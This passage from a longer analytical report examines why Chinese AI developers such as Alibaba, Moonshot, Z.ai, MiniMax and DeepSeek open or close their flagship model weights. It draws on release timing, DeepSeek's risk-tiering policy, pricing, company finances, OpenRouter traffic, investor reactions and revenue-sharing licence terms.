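| Tencent | Leading Hunyuan models | As of April 2026 | Closed |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 (video) | As of April 2026 | Closed |
| Huawei | Pangu Pro MoE | June 2025 | Open |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | Open |

The entries for Tencent and ByteDance follow ChinaTalk's April article. Tencent may be about to publish more. In early December, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha, mentioned that Tencent and Alibaba had both announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make open release less risky. A company that never meant to publish such models would have little reason to do this.

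DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new family, under the MIT licence. According to DeepSeek (2026), it beat the older V4-Pro in tests. DeepSeek decided to phase out V4-Pro and send its customers' requests to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek's best model at that point was therefore open, even though it belonged to the cheaper tier.

Moonshot seems not to have published another flagship after K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, still used that model to represent Moonshot in a comparison published on 5 December. At launch, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* described it as the company's most capable open-weight model. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights.

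Several developers now sell a model for a week or two before they publish it. Moonshot was the only provider of K3 for 11 days and of K3.1 Pro for up to 13, and Alibaba was the only provider of Qwen3.8-Max for nine or ten. These periods are short, but developers also replace their flagship models quickly. Moonshot replaced K3 after 99 days, so it was the only provider for a ninth of the time K3 was its best model. Demand is also likely to be highest just after a launch, when Moonshot had to turn subscribers away.

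Z.ai and MiniMax both launched models that they planned to open later. On 23 November, Z.ai made GLM-5.4 available to subscribers of its coding service. It said that API access would follow a safety assessment and that it planned to publish the weights "in a responsible way", without giving a date, according to *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a notice from the business news service Yicai (第一财经). MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December and planned to open it some weeks later, the technology site ifanr (爱范儿) reported in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

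MiniMax's launch post placed M4 at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models" before anyone outside the company could download it. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis listed it as closed two days later. Both descriptions are defensible, since MiniMax was describing its plan and Artificial Analysis was describing what users could get on 5 December. A count of open models on a given day will probably misclassify a few that have been announced as open but can't yet be downloaded.

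The delays before the K3 and Qwen3.8-Max weights appeared are weak evidence that Qwen4-Max's weights will follow. The main difference is that Moonshot and Alibaba had promised those weights in advance, whereas Alibaba's promise for Qwen4 was about smaller models. By 5 December, Qwen4-Max had also been on sale for 19 days, longer than either earlier model had been when its weights appeared.

### Were Chinese companies going closed in April 2026?

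In *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, ChinaTalk argued that Chinese developers were closing their models because they were short of money. Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni as hosted products, Z.ai had kept GLM-5-Turbo closed, and the best Chinese video models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, were proprietary.

It was partly true that Chinese developers were closing their models that spring. Alibaba had published its largest Qwen3.5 model in February, so keeping Qwen3.6-Plus closed in April was a step back. But Alibaba had done the same the previous September, and it also published smaller Qwen3.6 models in April. GLM-5-Turbo was a variant of GLM-5, which Z.ai had already published. The two video models had never been open, so they were not evidence that developers were closing their models.

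By August, the headlines had shifted from closed models to open ones. Lv reported that DeepSeek launched the official V4 Pro on the same day Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, and described these releases, along with K3 and GLM-5.2, as part of a broader trend towards open weights. Meta had also just published an open model and said it would release its flagship's weights.

ChinaTalk expected that companies would still try to attract attention with open models that were "quite" good but not at the Chinese frontier. This part of its forecast failed most clearly, because Moonshot openly released K3, which was at that frontier.

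Qwen4-Max then lent some support to ChinaTalk's April article. If all the other leading developers had followed Alibaba in November, the article would look prescient and the summer would look like a temporary departure from the trend. So far, they have not. Z.ai and MiniMax both announced plans to publish their flagships within 17 days of Alibaba's launch. These plans are recent and unfulfilled, and neither company has had to explain what happens if the delay becomes permanent.

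A reader who commented under ChinaTalk's article came closer, predicting a slow shift over several years towards a mixture of open and closed models. Evidence since then suggests that companies are becoming more selective about what they publish and when. ChinaTalk's explanation, the need for money, may therefore be more accurate than its headline. A company that needs money can sell a model for two weeks before publishing it, leave out image input, or write a licence that charges large hosts, all of which harm its reputation less than keeping the model closed.

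### Did firms open when matched and close when ahead?

Testing the prediction requires knowing whether a company was ahead of its open rivals when it made each decision. Companies choose flattering benchmarks for their launch posts, so independent results are better evidence where they exist.

Qwen4-Max is the hardest case to judge. Alibaba said it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, but the company's published charts were more mixed, according to Stan. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and K3.1 scored 67.2. On an Artificial Analysis test of work on whole software projects, Qwen4-Max scored 26 percent, K3.1 Pro 25 and GLM-5.4 28, according to IT之家. A customer comparing these numbers would conclude that an open model could do much the same job.

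| Decision | Position against open rivals | Choice | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | Ahead of DeepSeek V3 by its own tests, behind R1 on reasoning | Closed | No |
| Baidu, Ernie 4.5, June 2025 | Level or behind | Opened | Yes |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Ahead | Opened | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Just behind K3 | Opened | Yes |
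| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Level on some coding tests, behind on another | Closed | No |
| MiniMax, M4, December 2026 | Level with K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's overall index | Promised to open | Yes, if it keeps the promise |

Three out of six is no better than chance. The sample is also small, and another observer might classify a case or two differently. For instance, if Alibaba's managers believed their own coding results, they may have closed Qwen4-Max because they thought it was ahead. DeepSeek's record provides no evidence either way, because it publishes its main models whether it is ahead or behind.

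A developer's type of business is a better predictor of whether it opens a model than its competitive position is. All five pure-play developers have opened a flagship model, and the latest flagships from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are either open or due to be. Among the conglomerates, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which sell models through their own clouds, have each kept their newest flagship closed at some point in the past year or so. Huawei and Xiaomi, which sell chips and devices, have been more willing to open theirs.

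This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the simple rule, unless pure-play developers gain a lot from attention or lose few customers to other hosts.

The conglomerates' behaviour makes sense once their smaller models are taken into account. In the rule, *g* stood for the extra cloud sales that publishing a model brings. Alibaba already gets many of those sales from its smaller open models, so when it decides whether to publish its flagship, *g* should include only the sales that the flagship would add.

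The invented conglomerate from before would gain $60 million of cloud sales by publishing its flagship, at a 25 percent margin. If its small models already bring in $50 million of that, publishing the flagship adds only $10 million of sales, or $2.5 million of profit. With $10 million worth of attention, the total gain is $12.5 million. That is less than the $20 million the firm would lose by publishing, even after a rival has opened a similar model, so it keeps the flagship closed. Under the original assumptions, it would have opened the flagship.

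On this view, releasing small models openly makes Alibaba less likely to publish its large one. Its decision to publish the large model in August then needs a special explanation, and the release of K3 is a plausible one. K3 was larger than any earlier open model and drew unusual attention. Alibaba's licence also requires large hosts to pay, which reduces the profit it would lose by publishing.

### How much can the dates prove?

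Three days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Training a model that large takes more than three days, so Alibaba must have started before K3's launch. At most, the launch affected when Alibaba showed the model and whether it promised the weights.

Three days is a suggestive gap, but Chinese developers release models so often that some will follow each other closely by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rivals launch a notable open model once every 14 days on average, at random times. The chance that at least one appears in the *d* days before any given date is

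1 − e^(−*d*/14)

The chance of a coincidence is about 19 percent for a gap of three days and about 63 percent for two weeks. So when a company announces an open model two weeks after a rival, the timing is almost no evidence of a reaction. Alibaba's three-day gap is somewhat better evidence, but a coincidence would not be surprising.

Launches also cluster for reasons unrelated to any particular rival. Shanghai holds its World AI Conference in July most years, and companies like to have something to show there. A new supply of chips or a change in the government's attitude could also lead two developers to publish in the same month, even if neither was paying attention to the other.

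Alibaba's earlier choices are better evidence of how it responds to open rivals than the three-day gap. It did not publish Qwen2.5-Max after R1, Qwen3-Max after Kimi K2, or Qwen3.7-Max after Moonshot's K2.5, which came out in January 2026, so open rivals alone had not been enough to make it publish. Either K3 put more pressure on Alibaba than the earlier models did, or something inside Alibaba had changed. Its planning documents could settle this, for example if they showed that until 16 July managers had meant to keep Qwen3.8-Max closed.

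In November, Alibaba decided to keep Qwen4-Max closed, although Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro less than two weeks earlier. This does not prove that Alibaba ignored Moonshot. Without a strong open rival, it might have charged more for Qwen4-Max or published nothing from the Qwen4 family. Stan reports that Alibaba had also become more worried about misuse, and removed training data that could improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills. But concern about misuse cannot be the whole explanation, because Moonshot took a similar precaution with K3.1 Pro and then published it.

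There is less evidence on how developers respond when a rival closes a model. Moonshot published K3 after the closed releases of spring 2026, and Z.ai and MiniMax kept their plans to publish after Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. A rival's decision to close a model may even make openness more attractive, because the next developer to publish has less competition for attention. MiniMax may get more publicity by opening a flagship just after Alibaba declined to than it would have in mid-August, when DeepSeek and Alibaba both opened theirs.

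### DeepSeek's rule for closing a model

On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk management policy that bases its release decisions partly on what rivals have released. The policy sorts each new DeepSeek model into one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

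| Level | Ability in the area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | As for L2, plus a sufficient margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

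A rival's open release can therefore make it easier for DeepSeek to publish. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at L2 in that area and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1. Releasing it now adds less to what attackers can already download, though the model itself is no safer. Commey uses a model to make the same argument about substitutes.

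The rule resembles the commercial prediction, since DeepSeek is free to publish when an open rival has matched it and faces more obstacles when it is ahead. But the reasons differ, and the rule compares models by area of risk. DeepSeek could easily publish a model that led its rivals in ordinary programming but trailed them in every area of risk. The same document restated DeepSeek's commitment to open weights.

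Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, though users had saved copies. Until DeepSeek restores or replaces it, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule applies to the company's next large models, such as the V4.1-Pro it announced in September.

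## Can open release pay for itself in a price war?

Z.ai and MiniMax, the two Chinese pure-play developers that publish accounts, cannot yet pay for their research out of sales. In the first half of 2026, each spent more than twice its revenue on research and development. Alibaba's cloud business made a profit of about 8.8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in a single quarter. Alibaba can therefore use open models to sell computing, while the pure-play developers have so far depended on investors to keep publishing theirs.

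### Why open weights push prices down

Once a developer publishes its weights, competition among hosts pushes the price of using the model towards the cost of computing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, makes this point about R1. After the release, the cost of renting chips limited the price of using R1, whatever DeepSeek wanted to charge.

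Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host rents sixteen chips at $3 an hour each, or $48 an hour in total, and that the chips produce 10 million tokens an hour when fully busy. Each million tokens then costs the host $4.80. If the developer charges $15, the host can charge $10 and make a good profit, until another host offers $7 and a third offers $6. The price stops falling a little above $4.80, unless the licence makes hosts share their revenue with the developer.

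That $4.80 includes nothing for training the model, which the developer paid for and the hosts did not. The developer cannot recover that money from hosted access at a price near $4.80.

The cost also depends on how busy the chips are. A host that fills only half its capacity pays $9.60 per million tokens, so a developer with many customers may be the cheapest host of its own model. Liang says this is true of DeepSeek. If chip rents rise by a third, the lowest price a host can afford to charge rises from $4.80 to $6.40.

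### Prices from 2024 to 2026

The Chinese price war began with an open model, but companies with closed models soon undercut it. In May 2024 DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million input tokens for V2. On 15 May ByteDance offered its main Doubao model for 0.8 yuan. Six days later Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two of its smaller Ernie models free.

None of those three companies had published the weights of the models it was discounting, so no outside host was undercutting them. They were rich companies competing for customers and could afford very low prices for a while. Open weights are therefore only one cause of low prices in China, and closing the models would not necessarily end the price war.

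The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens for some of the main models since then.

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek V2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | about 0.14 | about 0.44 |

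The best Chinese models have become more expensive. Moonshot charged five times as much for input to K3 as it had for K2 a year earlier, and six times as much for output. R1 had cost less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI's comparable model, o1-preview, whereas K3 cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even that comparison understates the cost of using K3, because K3 produces so many output tokens. According to Taboga, it produced about 130 million on the Artificial Analysis test suite, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Running the whole suite cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2.

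Meanwhile, the price of any given level of ability kept falling, so a developer can charge more for a new flagship only briefly. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the source for the GLM-5.3-Flash entry, puts the model's price at a tenth of GLM-5.2's and its performance above GLM-5.2's. If those figures are right, a customer in August 2026 paid about the same for input as DeepSeek had charged for V2 in 2024, and got a far better model.

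Chang reported in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* that Alibaba had raised its cloud and storage prices by up to 34 percent by the spring of 2026. Analysts linked both the increase and Alibaba's closed models that spring to competition in online shopping, which was reducing the group's profits. Anyone who hosts an open model on Alibaba's cloud pays the higher prices, so Alibaba can profit from a chip shortage even when customers use a rival's model.

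American companies have had to respond too. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two of its smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna by 80 percent and Terra by 20 percent, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 still cost $10 per million output tokens in August, more than twice as much as GLM-5.2. Chinese developers could raise prices somewhat and still charge less, though each has to worry that the others will not follow.

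### Revenue and losses at Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their half-year accounts are the best evidence of what a developer of open models can earn. The table converts Z.ai's figures at about 6.72 yuan to the dollar. The MiniMax figures come from *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源* (卜, 2026).

| January to June 2026, $ million | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
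| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of providing the service) | 37 | 21 |
| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
| Net loss | 308 | 358 |
| Adjusted net loss | 292 | 293 |

Compared with the first half of 2025, revenue grew by about 400 percent at Z.ai and 283 percent at MiniMax. Net losses fell by 12 percent at Z.ai and 11 percent at MiniMax. But the adjusted loss, which is the better guide to the business because it leaves out items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, grew by 12 percent at Z.ai and more than doubled at MiniMax.

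In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 85 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. A year later, it earned 86.5 percent from hosted access through its API. Z.ai attributes the change to better models and its decision to move away from selling software licences. Its free MIT-licensed weights may also have contributed, since a bank that can install GLM itself has less reason to buy a licence.

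The change made Z.ai bigger but less profitable per sale. According to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), its overall gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) fell from 50 percent to 26.4 percent. But the margin on its API business rose from −0.4 percent to 24.6 percent, so even in a price war, Z.ai now sells access for more than it costs to provide. Z.ai says it cut the cost of producing a token by 80 percent between the start of the year and the summer, using more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

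But the extra gross profit, about 156 million yuan, covered less than a third of the 537 million yuan increase in research spending. The company would have lost less money, at least in the short run, if it had grown just as fast without raising its research budget, but that probably wasn't possible because rivals replace their flagship models every few months.

Sales have accelerated since June. Z.ai told investors that its annualised revenue, calculated by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, reached $1.6 billion in August. That month therefore brought in about $133 million, nearly as much as the whole first half. Six months at that rate would bring in $800 million and, at a 24.6 percent gross margin, a gross profit of about $197 million. That is less than the $317 million Z.ai spent on research in the first half. Z.ai would need a gross margin of about 40 percent to cover that spending,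 and it would still have to pay for sales and administration.

Z.ai could soon break even if its costs keep falling and customers keep buying at the August rate. It is harder to tell how much of this would be due to openness. Z.ai's accounts separate hosted access from installations, but they combine income from published models with income from closed ones such as GLM-5-Turbo. Some customers surely found Z.ai because its models were free to download. Other users pay different hosts for GLM, and that revenue doesn't appear in Z.ai's accounts.

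### Alibaba makes its money on computing

Alibaba's cloud and chip businesses had revenue of 60.97 billion yuan ($9.1 billion) between July and September 2026, up 53 percent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). That is more than sixty times what Z.ai earned in the first half of the year. 程 (2026) reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that the operating margin was 14.5 percent and that AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan. That margin implies a profit of about 8.8 billion yuan, enough to pay for Z.ai's half-year research budget four times over.

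However, this profit leaves out much of the cost of developing Qwen. Alibaba (2026) explained in its results for the June quarter that in the spring of 2026 it combined its cloud business with its chip company, T-Head, and began to report its model laboratories separately. The laboratories and AI applications had revenue of only 4.44 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026) reported that their loss grew and that the group as a whole spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in, partly because it was building data centres.

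Alibaba loses money on models and makes money on the computers that run them. This doesn't prove that open models brought in the cloud customers, because some customers rent computers to run DeepSeek or Kimi, or to train their own models, and would have come whatever Alibaba did with Qwen. But the cloud profits let Alibaba keep publishing open models at a loss for years. It can also stop whenever a flagship seems more valuable closed, as it did with Qwen4-Max, because its cloud does not depend on any one model.

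### Moonshot ran out of computing power

Moonshot is still private, so its revenue figures come only from reports. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue above $100 million in early March and above $300 million in mid-June. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) gives $200 million for April.

In the software business, ARR traditionally stands for annual recurring revenue, which counts only subscriptions and other income likely to repeat. AI companies often use it to mean annual run rate, which is recent revenue of every kind scaled up to a year. LatePost points out that Chinese developers have not always made clear which they mean. If Moonshot's $300 million is a run rate, the company's revenue in June was about $25 million.

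Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July, which kept its chips for customers who were already paying. LatePost explains that a model company, unlike an ordinary software company, needs more computing power for each additional sale. Moonshot must therefore find more chips before it can sell more subscriptions, whereas a maker of office software can sell a million more copies at almost no cost.

The pause also complicates the idea of a price war. A company with more customers than it can serve doesn't need to cut prices, and K3 was already several times as expensive as GLM-5.2. Demand for the best open model exceeded supply in July even at $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot could perhaps have charged more for a few weeks.

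DeepSeek earned much less than its fame would suggest. Its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($71 million), according to a report by The Information that LatePost cites. That was still about ten times its revenue for all of 2025.

### Did Chinese developers lack the money to stay open?

ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese developers were short of money. As evidence, it said that Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor who helped Alibaba get started, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese developers. It also said that the Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but had barely begun to support the laboratories, and that Western venture capital went only to American laboratories.

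Growing sales abroad are the most obvious evidence that open release might pay for itself. MiniMax earned $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, which was 61 percent of its revenue and more than three times what it earned there a year earlier. Cynthia Zhang, founding partner of the venture capital firm FutureX Capital, said in October that Chinese developers' sales were growing rapidly, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). She expects revenue to move from closed models to open ones, but she invests in AI companies and gave no sales figures for the developers.

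This growth is evidence against only a small part of ChinaTalk's argument. MiniMax's revenue abroad covered less than a quarter of its research spending. Much of the company's income comes from consumer products such as Hailuo, its video generator, so its foreign sales don't measure what open weights earn.

Zhang's own example supports ChinaTalk. She said that Fireworks AI, a Californian inference provider that runs Chinese open models for large companies, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. MiniMax's reached $800 million in August, according to 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Fireworks, which trains none of these flagship models, may therefore be earning more than MiniMax, which trains its own. Some of Fireworks' revenue presumably comes from other models, but the rest is revenue the Chinese developers would want for themselves.

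Money from investors is a better answer to ChinaTalk than revenue from customers. On 13 July 2026 Z.ai, then legally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, sold new shares amounting to about 4 percent of the company for HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) (*Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*, 2026). This would pay for more than six years of research at the first half's rate of spending. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its funding round. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), and has since sought more at a valuation of $50 billion. It hopes to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*.

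That is more than $13 billion for three developers that publish the weights of their flagship models. ChinaTalk was right that sales could not pay for the models, but it underestimated how much capital investors would provide a few months later. Their open models had made the companies famous, which may be part of why investors found them attractive.

The money can also run out quickly. Z.ai raised HK$4.9 billion, after costs, when it listed in January, and had spent 94 percent of it by the end of June. The July sale came at a good moment. A company spending this fast needs investors to stay enthusiastic, and one strong rival model may change their minds.

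### Who uses Chinese models, and who gets the money?

The most widely quoted evidence that Chinese models are winning customers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to many models and hosts. Taboga estimated its weekly traffic for three dates. The American share in these estimates covers only closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four American developers' closed models, trillion tokens | Their share |
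|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, the American developers' share fell sharply, but their traffic nearly tripled. Cheap open models seem to have brought in a great deal of new use as well as taking some from closed ones. The other 77 percent includes open models from American companies and models from smaller developers, as well as Chinese models. By 11 October, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones on OpenRouter for 24 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global.

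OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and can switch between them easily. Its figures leave out banks with OpenAI contracts, programmers who subscribe to Claude Code, and most people in China who use Doubao or Qwen through an app. Changes in share on OpenRouter are an early sign of what price-sensitive programmers are doing, but they may exaggerate what everyone else will do.

Tokens are also a poor measure of income. Liu reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August were Chinese, yet Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty kinds of task. Prices explain most of the difference. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. If the American group's models had cost $1.86 in July 2026 and all others $0.23,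 the American developers would have received about 70 percent of the money for 23 percent of the tokens.

A single test can also distort the count. In August, Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and another platform, OpenCode, under the false name Ox-Alpha. In six days the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens across the two platforms, more than OpenRouter's entire traffic in the July week. Developers usually offer such anonymous test models for free, so much of this traffic may have brought Z.ai attention but no revenue.

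### How investors reacted to Kimi K3

Taboga compared share prices around two Chinese releases, R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026. For each share or index, he calculated the percentage change between the closing prices on the first and last days of a short period. He chose the periods based on market commentary, which described a delayed reaction to R1 and an immediate one to K3. He did not adjust for movements in the wider market.

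| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |

R1 mainly hurt chip companies, because investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. K3 was expensive to use and gave them no reason to think so. According to Taboga, investors learned from K3 that one more company could sell a model of that quality. The companies with the most similar products suffered most. Before K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model on the Artificial Analysis index.

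Taboga argues that complementary assets protected the conglomerates. Customers buy a working service, which, besides the model, needs computers, software to direct it, connections to other programs, and someone to hold responsible if the service fails. Publishing the weights gives competitors none of this. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also have customers for their clouds, games and phones. Taboga compares open weights with the free software of the 1990s, which moved profits away from firms whose main product now had a free substitute and toward companies selling infrastructure and support.

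He warns against attributing the price changes to the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July, investors were also reassessing chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. These events could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the falls do not give even an upper limit on the effect of K3.

Z.ai's share sale, which Taboga does not list, may also have contributed to the fall. The company had issued nearly 20 million new shares two days before his July period began, and some buyers may have sold quickly. The price was already volatile, and the new shares sold for HK$1,588, 47 percent below Z.ai's 22 June high of HK$2,980. A 35 percent fall is still very large, and K3 is the most likely single cause, but a fall of that size was less unusual for Z.ai than it would have been for Alibaba.

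The conglomerates' shares may also have fallen little because AI is a small part of their business, which is a simpler explanation than protection. Alibaba's model laboratories and AI applications bring in only about 1.6 percent of its revenue. If investors valued them in proportion to revenue and cut that value by 35 percent, as they did Z.ai's, Alibaba's shares would fall by about 0.6 percent, close to the 0.7 percent that Taboga found. Investors probably value the AI business more highly than its revenue implies, so the real effect would be larger. But a conglomerate's share price could barely move even if its models had no protection. Alibaba and Tencent also own stakes in Moonshot, which K3 made more valuable.

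Which explanation is right may not matter for a company's survival. A conglomerate whose model business loses a third of its value can keep paying its researchers with income from shopping or games. Z.ai cannot, although it is trying to build some complementary assets. It sells a coding subscription, has developed software to run its models on Chinese chips, and set aside about 15 percent of the money from the July sale for expansion, investments and acquisitions.

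The fall in July also cannot show how openness affected Z.ai, because K3's weights were not available until ten days later. Investors were reacting to a strong model and a promise to publish it, and they might have been almost as alarmed if K3 had been closed.

Customers were less alarmed than investors. Z.ai's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion at the end of August. K3 did not stop this growth, though it might have slowed it. But Z.ai's shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, a quarter below the July sale price. At that price, Z.ai would have had to issue a third more shares to raise the same $4 billion.

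## Do revenue-sharing licences keep models open?

In 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax changed their licences to get a share of what inference providers earn from their models. A revenue-sharing licence lets most people use the weights for free but requires large inference providers to sign a separate commercial agreement with the developer. Stricter terms seem to have helped get one MiniMax model published, but they did not stop Alibaba from keeping its next flagship closed.

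### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 added only one requirement to the MIT text, that very large products display the model's name. Willison points out that Moonshot no longer calls its licence "modified MIT" in the K3 release.

The licence that Moonshot AI published with K3 still begins by allowing anyone to run, copy, modify and sell the weights and accompanying code free of charge, provided that they keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

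The main restriction applies to companies with a "Model as a Service" business, which gives outsiders access to a model, usually through a paid API, and lets them control its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so a small hosting business in a large group needs an agreement even if it earns almost nothing from K3.

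The definition excludes companies that only build K3 into a specific feature, such as a tool that drafts contracts, and companies that forward requests to a third-party host.

A separate clause requires any commercial product that uses K3 to prominently display "Kimi K3" on its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Both requirements exempt internal use and access through Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners". The exemption for partners' customers gives hosts a reason to sign with Moonshot, because a large software company can avoid the display rule by buying from a host that has signed. The exemption may have grown out of an earlier case in which, according to a commenter on MiniMax's Hugging Face page, the coding company Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and relied on Fireworks' agreement with Moonshot.

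The hospital that summarises its patients' files with K3 needs no agreement, however large it is, because it doesn't sell access to the model.

Nothing in the licence sets a percentage or a fee. Moonshot negotiates those privately.

### What would a provider owe?

A provider with $30 million of yearly revenue, $4 million of it from K3, is over Moonshot's threshold and has to negotiate. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters story from 26 August, reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the three American companies' revenue from K3. At 30 percent, this provider would owe $1.2 million a year.

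However, anonymous sources gave 30 percent as the upper figure in talks with much bigger companies. They also said Moonshot had outlined similar terms to other major customers. A small provider may have got a better deal.

The same provider would owe Alibaba nothing if it earned its $4 million from Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba's threshold is $50 million in any 12 consecutive months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The table applies the other developers' terms to this provider.

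| Model | Who needs the developer's agreement | Yearly revenue threshold | The $30 million provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Hosts | $20 million, whole group | Must negotiate |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants | $50 million, total revenue | Owes nothing |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants | Any revenue | Must negotiate |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users | Any revenue | Must negotiate |
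| MiniMax M3 | Larger commercial users | $20 million from products that use the model | Must send a notice and credit MiniMax |
| GLM-5.3 | The largest hosts, which must pass a security review | $10 billion, whole group | Owes nothing |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nobody | None | Owes nothing |

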